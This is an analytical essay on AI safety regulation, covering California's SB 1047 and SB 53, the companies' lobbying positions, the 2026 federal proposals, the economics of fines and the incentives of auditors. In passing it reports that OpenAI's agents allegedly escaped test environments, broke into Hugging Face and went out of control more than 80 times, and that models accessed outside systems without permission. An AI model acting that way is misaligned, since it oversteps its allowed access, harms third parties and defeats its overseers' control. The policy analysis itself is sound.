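The committee amended the bill in mid-August. Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) reports that the amendments removed the criminal penalties and the Frontier Model Division. They also changed the required standard from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care", which the campaign document *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* calls the most common standard in liability law. Wiener said the changes took Anthropic's concerns into account, according to the Los Angeles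 Times (2024). The bill kept a smaller Board of Frontier Models to set thresholds and regulate audits, according to MultiState's *California Committee Advances Major AI Legislation But with Changes*.

On 21 August, the day of OpenAI's letter, Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill was now about halfway between the original and the version Anthropic had proposed. It believed the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but said it was not certain. It still disliked the rules for auditors, the attorney general's power to seek injunctions before any harm, and the 72-hour deadline, but it thought the remaining burdens were probably manageable.

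The amendments won over few other opponents. Members of Congress acknowledged the improvements in a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), but found substantial problems with the bill's underlying design. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked Newsom to veto the bill, and he did in September. According to Longterm Wiki's *SB 1047*, he thought the bill regulated models by their size rather than by how people used them, so it would miss small models in dangerous settings and burden large ones in harmless settings.

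### What SB 53 kept

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics and other experts for advice, and in 2025 Wiener tried again with SB 53, which had a more modest aim. According to a press release on the California State Senate website, the bill would turn the voluntary commitments of Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic into law, creating a level playing field. Requiring companies to do what they already do still has some value. Wiener had argued during the SB 1047 debate that nobody knows who will run these companies in five years, or what profit pressures they will face.

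The table compares the two bills with Anthropic's requests of July 2024.

| | Anthropic's request, July 2024 | SB 1047 as passed, 2024 | SB 53, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Safety framework** | Publish one; developer decides its contents | Publish one that meets detailed standards | Publish one and follow it |
| **Release at unreasonable risk** | Rely mainly on liability after harm | Forbidden | Not forbidden |
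| **Yearly outside audit** | No request | Required from 2026 | Not required |
| **Incident reports** | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| **State body** | No Frontier Model Division | Board of Frontier Models | No new regulator |
| **Checks on computing customers** | Remove | Required | Not required |
| **Liability for catastrophes** | Weigh the quality of the framework | Weigh the quality of the framework | No new liability |

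SB 53 also dropped the requirement that developers be able to shut a model down. It kept protections for whistleblowers and added a requirement for a transparency report on each new model. Violations carry civil fines that are small relative to a frontier developer's revenue.

SB 53 resembles Anthropic's requests much more closely than SB 1047 did, including the 15-day deadline. But SB 53 left out shared liability for catastrophes, which Anthropic had called the core of its proposal. In August 2024, Anthropic warned Newsom that a company could declare very weak safety practices and face nothing worse than public disapproval if the law only required transparency. A year later, Anthropic endorsed a bill that relied mainly on transparency, and compared it favourably with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. These positions are compatible, since a disclosure law is better than no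 law. But Anthropic already published a safety framework, so its endorsement is weak evidence of how much regulation it would accept.

By September 2026, OpenAI had "pushed to toughen a law it originally opposed" in California, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*. The passage doesn't name the law, but it is most likely SB 53, because SB 1047 never became law.

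### The proposals of 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic asked Congress for much stricter rules than it had accepted in California. Quartz reported that the company wanted developers to test their models for four kinds of catastrophic risk: biological weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, loss of control over AI systems, and AI that speeds up its own development. Developers would publish summaries of the results, have at least one qualified outside evaluator review them, and protect their models from theft. The government could delay or block a dangerous release, and fines would depend on a company's worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations. State laws would stay in force unless Congress passed something at least as rigorous as Anthropic's proposal.

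Anthropic's proposed rules would cover models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the SB 1047 threshold, but only if the company has more than $500 million in AI revenue or spends more than $1 billion on AI research. A start-up that trained a $150 million model could therefore be exempt, though SB 1047 might have covered it.

Anthropic had argued against enforcement before harm in the summer of 2024, and now it wanted a government agency to be able to stop a release before harm. In its August 2024 letter, it had said that more prescriptive rules might make sense in "as little as 2-3 years", once developers knew more about what worked. It had also predicted that models might become capable of serious misuse within one to three years. The company changed its position roughly when it had said it might, which is some evidence that its 2024 reasons were sincere.

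Altman and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published proposals within about five weeks of Anthropic's. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* compares the three. All of them wanted outsiders to test the most powerful models before release, and all wanted a body that could restrict access to a model it considered too dangerous. They disagreed about who should have that power:

- **Amodei** wanted a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. It could block a model from its first day.
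- **Hassabis**, in July, proposed a body that the industry would pay for and the federal government would oversee. His model was FINRA, through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. Its reviews would be voluntary at first and could later become a condition for selling a model.
- **Altman**, in the *Financial Times*, proposed an international forum led by the United States and modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. It would certify companies and countries, and those that refused to comply could lose access to frontier models and markets.

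These differences matter more than the agreement on testing. Amodei's proposed agency could have blocked releases as soon as Congress created it. Hassabis's body would have depended on companies' cooperation for an unspecified period, and Altman's plan required governments to agree with each other. Altman, Musk and Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella all praised Hassabis's proposal, but their praise commits them to very little because the scheme would start out voluntary.

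This sudden interest arose partly because the federal government had already started to intervene. By July it had restricted or delayed access to models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, with no settled procedure. A company that expects the government to interfere with its releases may prefer a predictable rule to an improvised order, whatever it thinks about safety.

OpenAI went further in September and asked Congress to pass mandatory national rules before it adjourned. According to The Next Web, the proposed rules would require common protocols for testing and independent assessment, stronger cybersecurity, incident reports, monitoring for misaligned behaviour, and alignment tests that a model must pass before release. Developers would also have to give prompt written notice when a model got around its security controls. The rules would apply to models based on what they can do, not how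 much computing went into them. OpenAI wanted federal experts to handle technical reviews and national security questions.

In the same announcement, OpenAI backed four California bills, on independent evaluation, standards for auditors, screening for biological threats and the protection of children who use chatbots. It described its approach as "reverse federalism", in which states build a common standard that Congress later adopts. This was a real change from 2024, when it told Wiener that frontier models needed federal rules rather than state ones. But OpenAI supports state laws selectively, and it has warned states against regulating areas that it thinks belong to federal experts. Its president, Greg Brockman, has put his own money into a political fund that campaigns against state AI rules.

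The Next Web objects that a large developer already does everything on OpenAI's list, while a smaller one would have to build a new department. The first claim seems a little too strong. OpenAI's models had recently broken out of test environments, and a legal duty to report such escapes would take away OpenAI's choice about what to disclose and when. A mandatory test before release would also bind OpenAI when it was behind its competitors and tempted to skip the test. The benefits of both rules depend on who judges the tests and what happens when a model fails.

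### Positions by type of rule

The table below lists the companies' positions, starting with the two drafts that drew the most opposition. A dash means there is no record of the company's position, not that the company is neutral.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta | Microsoft | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU "high-risk" duties for general-purpose models** | Against (2022) | — | Against (by 2023) | — | Against (by 2023) | — |
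| **SB 1047 as a whole** | Against (Aug 2024) | For if amended (July 2024); cautiously favourable (Aug 2024) | Against unless amended (2024) | Against (2024) | Against (2024) | — (Musk personally for, Aug 2024) |
| **Disclosure** | For (2023, Sept 2026) | For (2024, 2025, June 2026) | — | — | — | — |
| **Outside audit or testing** | For (2023, Sept 2026) | Worried about audit rules (Aug 2024); for (June 2026) | For, voluntary at first (July 2026) | — | — | — |
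| **Licensing** | For (2023); international certification (summer 2026) | — | Possible later (July 2026) | — | — | — |
| **Power to block** | For (2023); mandatory tests before release (Sept 2026) | Wanted it very limited (July 2024); for (June 2026) | Possible later (July 2026) | — | — | — |
| **Liability** | — | For, after a catastrophe (July 2024) | — | Against for open models (2024) | — | — |

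OpenAI and Anthropic account for most of the entries, partly because they have published the most detailed proposals. Those proposals also make them easier to accuse of inconsistency than Meta, Microsoft or xAI, which have said less about which rules they would accept. In July 2026, Axios reported that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was writing his own proposal.

Liability has the least support. Only Anthropic is on record as asking for it, and the 2026 proposals, as reported, rely on testing, fines and control over releases instead. This may be because liability would cost the companies more. A developer can budget for a test, but one lawsuit after a disaster could bankrupt it. It may also be because the proposals are meant to prevent disasters, and lawsuits come only after the harm is done.

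Companies have generally been more enthusiastic about rules that were far off than about rules that were about to bind them. Altman asked for licences when Congress was not close to creating any, and the federal proposals of 2026 also came when a law seemed distant. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported in September that neither President Trump nor Congress was rushing to act. But OpenAI, Google and Microsoft tried to soften the EU's rules while legislators were writing them, and most of the large developers opposed SB 1047 when it neared a vote.

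Anthropic is a partial exception. It endorsed SB 53 before the bill became law, and it leaned towards supporting SB 1047 a few weeks before the veto, though only after getting the bill weakened. OpenAI has been less consistent. It called for licences in 2023, opposed SB 1047 in 2024, wanted rules that wouldn't slow it down in 2025 and asked for mandatory rules in 2026.

Growing danger could explain the change in 2026 just as well as politics. Models had become much more capable since 2024, and several had accessed outside systems without permission. It is hard to tell which explanation is right while Congress does nothing, because a company risks little by calling for federal rules until there is a bill to vote on. OpenAI's support for the four California bills is better evidence of a real change, because those bills could become law within weeks, and Newsom signed two of them the same week.

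## Do companies prefer rules they can evade?

Letters and endorsements show which rules a company asked for, but not how much those rules would change what it does. A company can escape much of a rule's effect if the rule has one or more of these features:

- The company writes the standard that it has to meet.
- The company can revise that standard.
- The company controls the information that would reveal a violation.
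- The penalty is small compared with the cost of complying.

Anyone can check a proposed rule for each of these features. Having one of them doesn't necessarily make a rule ineffective. For instance, a company that writes its own standard but can't change it is still bound by what it wrote. Combinations of features weaken a rule more, and California's SB 53 has all four to some extent.

### How SB 53 does on the four tests

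*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) lets large developers set their own safety standards. A large developer's safety framework must describe how the company "approaches" ten topics, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its use of outside assessors and its protection of model weights. The law doesn't specify where the thresholds should be or how often the company should use outside assessors. Because the developer must then follow its framework, precise promises carry more legal risk than vague ones.

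A developer can also revise its framework whenever it likes. It has to publish any materially changed version, with a justification, within 30 days, but the new version doesn't have to be as strict as the old one. A company that expects to break a promise can therefore delete it first, as long as it discloses the change.

Much of the information stays with the company. Developers must report "critical safety incidents", but the theft of a model's weights or the loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. A model's deception of its developer counts even if nobody is hurt, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke deception and materially raises the risk of a catastrophe. OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so the break-in would probably count only if it met the conditions for deception. The reports are confidential,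 though from January 2027 the state will publish yearly summaries that don't name the companies.

SB 53 does give the state some other ways to learn about violations. Members of the public can report incidents, and the law protects employees who work on catastrophic risks if they report a danger or a violation. A company that redacts a published document must keep the full version for five years. Hirst and Hossain's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* reports that the attorney general planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" to help enforce the state's AI laws.

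SB 53 fines only large developers, up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for the fine. A frontier developer with annual revenue below $500 million still has to publish a basic transparency report, but the law sets no fine if it doesn't.

### When does a fine deter?

The economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 that people break a law when they expect to gain more than they lose. On this reasoning, a company that cares only about profit complies when

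C < p × F

where C is the cost of complying, p is the probability that the authorities detect and punish a violation, and F is the fine. If complying costs $2 million and the company expects punishment one time in four, the fine has to exceed $8 million.

Reuters reported in August 2026, citing an unnamed source, that Anthropic's recent revenue, scaled up to a full year, had passed $65 billion. That is about $178 million a day, so Anthropic takes in the maximum SB 53 fine about every eight minutes. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models can face fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. On $65 billion, 3 per cent is $1.95 billion, or about eleven days of revenue.

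Whether a fine deters a company depends on the cost of complying, not on the company's revenue. Suppose Anthropic would have to delay a model by a week to finish a test it had promised. If the delay cost it 1 per cent of that week's revenue, a figure invented for illustration, the company would lose about $12.5 million.

| | SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| **Maximum fine** | $1 million per violation | $1.95 billion |
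| **Equivalent revenue** | 8 minutes | 11 days |
| **Chance of punishment needed to deter** | Even certainty is not enough | About 0.6 per cent |

The EU would base its fine on turnover in the previous financial year, which is much lower than the run rate for a company growing this fast. But even a tenth of the fine in the table would deter Anthropic if it thought the chance of punishment was above about 6 per cent. SB 53 has no rule for counting violations. California would need to prove at least thirteen violations for the fines to exceed the cost of this delay.

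SB 53's fine works much better for duties that are cheap to meet and easy to check. Anyone can see that a developer has released a model without a transparency report, so the developer would almost certainly be caught, and a report that costs $200,000 to write is much cheaper than a $1 million fine. Testing a model thoroughly before staff use it inside the company is expensive, and outsiders can hardly tell whether a developer has kept a promise to do so. The fine therefore gives developers a good reason to publish their promises but much less reason to keep the expensive ones.

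### Reputation and other laws

A company that breaks the rules can also lose customers, recruits and investors. If L is the value of this loss, a company complies when C < p × (F + L). In the example above, if the chance of punishment is one in four, F + L has to exceed $50 million for the company to comply, so L has to exceed $49 million. This is less than 0.1 per cent of a year's revenue at Anthropic's reported rate, and a serious scandal could easily cost more. Reputation probably deters Anthropic much more than SB 53's fine does. But reputation only works as a deterrent if the public finds out about violations, which is why the confidentiality of incident reports matters so much.

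Other laws can also cost a company far more than SB 53 does. When California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face, it brought its two claims under older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, which is less than SB 53 allows. However, the state also wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. Such an order could take away whatever the company gained by being careless, if the court could work out the amount.

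The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards by saying it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight while failing to follow its own internal policies. If the court accepts this argument, a company that breaks a voluntary promise may have deceived its customers. Voluntary promises would then carry some legal risk, which a company could reduce by promising less.

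The complaint also alleges that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. A duty to report incidents achieves little if the developer doesn't notice them. OpenAI has told the attorney general's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state says it still doesn't know the full extent of the problem because the company hasn't answered "detailed questions", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The state had already served a subpoena, which the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) announced in October.

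OpenAI disputes this account. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), its spokesperson said the company had engaged constructively with the state, published detailed technical and independent reports, and strengthened its safeguards. He added that the lawsuit seemed to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. No court has ruled on the allegations.

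OpenAI's competitors face similar legal risks. Four days before California's suit, Public Citizen and three other advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) uses the same unfair-competition law and seeks a court order. In August, the *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) warned OpenAI that it may have violated state and federal law, including consumer-protection law. General laws like these are less predictable than a safety statute and usually apply only after something has gone wrong, but a company can't write their terms.

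### How companies kept their promises

The best study of compliance covers promises that carried no penalty for breaking them. In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight commitments to the White House, including testing models for dangerous capabilities, protecting model weights and reporting on safety. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company earned a point for each indicator that its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed it had met. Two authors scored every company separately, agreed on 76 per cent of the scores and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

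The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI did best with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77, Microsoft with 73, and Amazon and Meta with 67 each. Apple, which signed a year after the first companies, came last with 13 per cent.

A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its commitments, because companies got no points for actions they didn't publish evidence of, and most of the commitments didn't require publication. This matters most for the protection of model weights, where eleven companies scored zero, because a company might reasonably keep quiet about its defences. Some of the companies with low scores also don't develop many models, so they may have had few weights to protect. The paper gives the average score for this commitment as 17 per cent in one place and 22.9 per cent in another, but only 17 is compatible with its other figures.

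Other scores are probably too generous. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated images and audio, many because they don't make models that produce either. Wang and colleagues also credited any reasonable step toward a vague commitment, even if the company also acted against it.

The scores on individual commitments are more informative than the average. Every company published what its model could do, and Wang and colleagues attribute this to market forces, since publishing a model's capabilities also advertises it. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements to share non-public information with the government, and only Google and Inflection showed that they had given their trust and safety teams enough resources or authority. This is roughly what one would expect if companies keep the commitments that are good for business. But the study can't show what the companies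 would have done without the commitments, so it doesn't measure whether the commitments had any effect.

Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro is a clearer case because outsiders could see the lapse. Google had promised the White House that it would publish reports on significant new models. It released the model in March 2025 and published a model card, a document on the model's abilities and safety tests, about three weeks later. Google said the first release was experimental. SB 53 now requires a large developer to publish its transparency report no later than the release, but it exempts a model that the developer shares mainly for development or evaluation. A company might use the same excuse to claim this exemption, but the claim would be hard to defend if paying subscribers were already using the model.

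At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies also promised to publish safety frameworks by the following February, and four more joined later. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found twelve published frameworks and scored them against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. The twelve companies had published what they promised, so their low scores are due more to their freedom to write their own standards than to any breach of those standards.

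Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, used to commit the company to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic was free to revise the framework, and it dropped this pledge in the version that took effect on 24 February 2026. The company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

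The old pledge would have put Anthropic at the greatest disadvantage when its rivals were close behind, and the new version removes it in exactly that situation. Critics can fairly cite this as evidence that a company's own rules aren't reliable when following them would hurt the company. But a company that sincerely wanted everyone to be careful might also refuse to be careful alone, for the reasons in the prisoner's dilemma above. Anthropic made the change openly, and later that year it delayed its next training run though no pledge required it to. SB 53 would permit a similar change.

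The first prominent allegation that a company had broken SB 53 depended on how the company interpreted its own framework. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it classified as a "high" cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI's framework required special safeguards to prevent such a model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have them. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that OpenAI was confident it had complied. The company said it needed the safeguards only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that its tests and internal experts had found that this one could not. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive way to measure such independence.

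OpenAI explained its reading in the safety report released with the model. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, thought the original wording was clear and that OpenAI had not followed it. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no official finding is on record. Even if OpenAI's reading is correct, the case shows how much a company gains by writing its own rule. It can leave a term vague and explain later what it meant, and the state then has to prove that explanation wrong.

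### The White House Accord

The accord that six companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026 does worse than SB 53 on most of the tests. It is a single page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI agreed to monitor their models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and have a board committee oversee all of this.

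Under the accord, the companies will meet regularly to "establish standards and best practices", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). They can presumably revise these standards in the same way. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord doesn't create a common auditor or specify how to test a model.

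The accord could be stronger than SB 53 on information, since SB 53 only requires developers to describe how they use outsiders. But the auditors report to a committee of the company's board, and none of the four layers requires the company to publish the auditors' findings. The value of the audits also depends on who chooses and pays the auditors.

The accord has no penalty for companies that break it. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it is voluntary, and Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself. A company that publicly claimed to follow the accord and didn't might still face a lawsuit like California's. The accord also states that it "may make sense to codify these steps" in law later.

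Signing a weak accord doesn't show that the six companies wanted one they could evade or would have rejected a stronger one. The White House preferred a voluntary accord, and a company had little reason to offend the president by refusing to sign. OpenAI and Anthropic had both already asked Congress for mandatory rules.

### Did they choose weak rules because they were weak?

Most of the evidence so far concerns what companies do once a rule or promise exists. Companies sometimes interpret, revise or neglect their commitments, but this does not show that they supported those commitments because they expected to treat them this way. Wang and colleagues attribute some of the poor record to the White House commitments themselves, which were vague, applied the same terms to very different businesses and included no way to monitor the results. Even a company that wanted to comply might not have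 known how.

A company shows a preference for evadable rules more clearly when it asks for one even though a stricter rule would meet its stated concern. In an August 2025 letter, for example, OpenAI (2025) asked California to treat developers as compliant with the state's requirements once they signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models or entered into a safety agreement with a US federal agency. Its stated aim was to harmonise the rules, which is reasonable because reporting the same thing to several governments wastes effort. But a developer can sign an agreement without keeping it. A developer that signed the EU code would at least remain subject to European enforcement, whereas an agreement with a US agency could be voluntary and contain whatever the two sides negotiated.

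SB 53 shows that a state can avoid duplication without this weakness. It lets California accept a federal standard for incident reports in place of its own, but only if the federal standard is at least roughly as strict. A developer that then fails to meet the federal standard violates California's law. OpenAI could have asked for this arrangement, so its actual request is fairly good evidence that in 2025 it preferred a rule that was easier to satisfy on paper. However, a company that trusted the federal agency might have made the same request.

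Anthropic's record is mixed. Its 2024 proposal to let developers write their own protocols would have made the rule easier to evade, but it also wanted shared liability for catastrophes, which would have made evasion more expensive. In June 2026, Anthropic asked for revenue-based fines, which a company that only wanted an evadable rule would have no reason to do unless it thought Congress was unlikely to pass them. OpenAI's September request for mandatory tests before release is similar evidence, though OpenAI may also have thought Congress was unlikely to require them.

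The evidence is weaker for Google, Meta and Microsoft. Their opposition to SB 1047 doesn't show whether they objected to its stricter enforcement or its cost. The reviews Hassabis proposed would have been easy to avoid while they were voluntary, but voluntary reviews could also start before Congress passed a law.

Companies can defend flexible rules on their merits. Nobody knew in 2023 which tests would matter for the agents of 2026, and a law that specified tests in detail might have made developers spend time on the wrong ones. But a rule can be flexible without letting companies revise it themselves. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions of frontier models and developers. The state could review minimum standards for safety frameworks in the same way, if it had enough people who understood the technology.

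Published commitments also let outsiders check on a company, even if the company writes them itself. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI only because OpenAI had published its framework, and journalists could report that Anthropic had dropped its pledge because both versions were public. Outsiders can check what a company says it will do and notice when it fails to publish a document, but they can check what happens inside the company much less well. The public learned of OpenAI's 80 or more losses of control from a lawsuit, not from a transparency report.

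## What happens when a company chooses and pays its own evaluator?

A third-party evaluator is an outside body that tests a model or audits a developer's safety practices. It could find out whether a company has kept its promises. But its report is useful only if the evaluator would criticise a company that deserved it, and that depends partly on who hires the evaluator.

In most industries the company does. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, note that companies typically choose and pay their own auditors in fields as different as financial accounting and food safety. This can make auditors lenient even if nobody offers a bribe:

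1. The company picks an evaluator and agrees a fee.
2. If the report is critical, the company can hire a different evaluator next time.
3. An evaluator that wants to keep the client therefore has a reason to overlook problems.
4. Other companies learn which evaluators are lenient and hire them, so strict evaluators lose business.
5. A favourable report takes less work than a thorough one, so lenient evaluators can also charge less.

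An evaluator also has a reputation to lose. Suppose a lenient report raises the chance of keeping a client by q, the client's future business is worth V, and the evaluator loses L if somebody exposes the report, which happens with probability p. Leniency is profitable if

q × V > p × L

In a hypothetical case where V is $5 million and q is 40 per cent, leniency gains the evaluator $2 million on average. If exposure would cost it $20 million, it will be honest only if it thinks p, the chance of exposure, is above 10 per cent. A government can therefore make evaluators more honest by preventing clients from replacing them, which lowers q, or by re-checking their work, which raises p.

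### The experiment in Gujarat

Duflo and colleagues tested both remedies in Gujarat, an industrial state in India. In 1996 the state's High Court had ordered highly polluting plants to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visited in three seasons, measured the plant's pollution and sent a report to the plant and the state regulator. Among other safeguards, an audit firm couldn't audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports.

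Even so, regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the system produced unreliable information. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered all 473 plants in two regions that were subject to these audits, most of them textile factories. Duflo and colleagues randomly chose about half of the plants for a new system, which ran for two years and made four changes:

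- **Selection:** the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- **Payment:** a central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- **Re-checks:** staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- **Bonuses:** in the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

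The other plants kept the old system. Near the end of the second year, the engineers also re-measured pollution at a sample of these plants, so Duflo and colleagues could compare auditors' reports under each system with the plants' actual emissions.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants met the limit for particulate matter, an air pollutant, but the engineers found that 59 per cent exceeded it. Auditors reported 73 per cent of their readings as just under the limit, between 75 and 100 per cent of it, while only 19 per cent of the engineers' readings fell in that range. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as compliant.

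The new system cut these false reports by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more honestly at the plants under the new one. So the improvement can't be due only to the new system attracting more honest auditors.

Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings typically vary.) Water pollution was 0.30 standard deviations lower, while the difference in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group raised the estimate. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1 per cent of readings, the overall difference shrank to 0.11, although they had reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine.

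The share of readings within the legal limits barely rose, because the dirtiest plants made most of the pollution cuts and many stayed above the limit. This fits the regulator's practice of reserving its harshest penalties for the worst polluters. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off the utilities of about 10 per cent of the plants. Honest reports probably reduced pollution only because plants expected the regulator to act on them.

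Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. They argue that the parts depend on each other. If nobody re-checks a randomly assigned auditor, the plant can still pay for a false report. Auditors still benefit from a reputation for leniency if the regulator re-checks their work but plants choose them. A flat fee also has to cover the cost of the work, or auditors will skip some of it. Some separate evidence supports the bonuses, since reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, just as the bonuses began.

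### Who should pay for a bond rating?

Credit rating agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. Standard and Poor's (S&P) charged the investors who read its bond ratings until 1974, when it began charging the companies that issued the bonds. Its competitor Moody's had made the same change four years earlier (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012). Their paper, *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, uses this gap to compare the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds before and after S&P's switch.

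While S&P charged investors and Moody's charged issuers, S&P's ratings were lower. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose and no longer differed from Moody's. They rose only for bonds with a greater conflict of interest, meaning those expected to bring S&P higher fees or those with lower credit quality. If S&P had simply become more optimistic, it would probably have raised its other ratings too.

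But higher ratings may also be more accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that after agencies began charging issuers, they became better at predicting defaults relative to agencies that investors paid. It interprets the higher ratings that Jiang and colleagues found as more informative, not biased. The bond evidence is therefore considerably weaker than the evidence from Gujarat, where engineers could measure pollution directly.

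Evaluators can also favour clients other than the company they evaluate. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes preliminary evidence that credit raters paid by investors favour investors' interests. These raters were less biased when the rated company had more sophisticated investors, who could scrutinise the ratings. An AI evaluator that takes no money from developers may similarly have donors who want alarming or reassuring results. Publishing its methods would help other experts look for bias in either direction.

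### How far does this evidence apply to AI?

Gujarat's auditors measured known pollutants at known places and compared the results with a legal limit. There is no comparable agreement on how to test an AI model. Whether an evaluator finds a dangerous capability depends on which tasks it sets and how hard it tries to get the model to complete them, so two honest evaluators can reach different results. A regulator that re-checked their work would struggle to tell leniency from an honest difference in method. Bonuses for accuracy might then reward evaluators for copying the regulator's method.

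Re-checking an AI model is in one respect easier than re-checking a plant's emissions, which vary from day to day. The developer can give the re-checkers an identical copy of the model that the first evaluator tested.

Random assignment is also less useful when only a handful of organisations can test a frontier model. Gujarat had 42 audit firms working in the first year of the experiment. Having few evaluators makes it harder for a developer to shop around for a lenient one, but those evaluators also have few clients, so each client is worth more to them. If all clients are equally valuable, an evaluator with fifteen risks about 7 per cent of its income by offending one, while an evaluator with three risks a third.

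Bond ratings resemble AI evaluations in that they require judgement and come from a few well-known agencies. But over the years, enough borrowers default to show which agencies were too generous. AI catastrophes are too rare to provide the same feedback. A lenient AI evaluator might therefore keep its reputation for a long time, so re-checking evaluations is probably more important in AI, even though it is harder to do well.

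Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other sectors, so the 80 per cent improvement they found is not a reliable estimate for AI audits. But the experiment shows that formal safeguards can fail badly when companies choose and pay their auditors, and that the same auditors can report much more honestly under different rules.

### California's audit laws

In September 2026, Governor Newsom signed two California laws on AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405. SB 813 creates a class of auditors called "independent verification organizations", which a state agency designates as experts in assessing AI risks (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). The agency has until January 2028 to decide how auditors qualify for the designation and how they can lose it.

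Under SB 813, a designated auditor may charge market rates to the company it assesses, but the fee must not depend on the result. Although this prevents the company from paying extra for a favourable report, the company can still replace an auditor that writes a critical report, so auditors still have a reason to please their clients.

Auditors also propose their own tests and methods when they apply. An earlier version of the bill would have created a state commission to write standards for AI audits, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Under the final law, the agency is to draw on existing standards and consult working groups, which must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The agency will need the engineers' knowledge, but the engineers will be helping to decide how their own employers are audited.

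The state can suspend an auditor for misrepresentations in its reports or for conflicts of interest. But the law doesn't require anyone to repeat an auditor's tests, so the state may not learn that a report was too generous.

Under SB 813, developers don't have to hire a designated auditor, and the California State Senate press release calls the framework voluntary. A developer that does hire one can cite the audit if it is sued over harm from its model, but the audit doesn't settle the case. An early version of the bill offered much stronger protection, civil immunity for certified models, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025).

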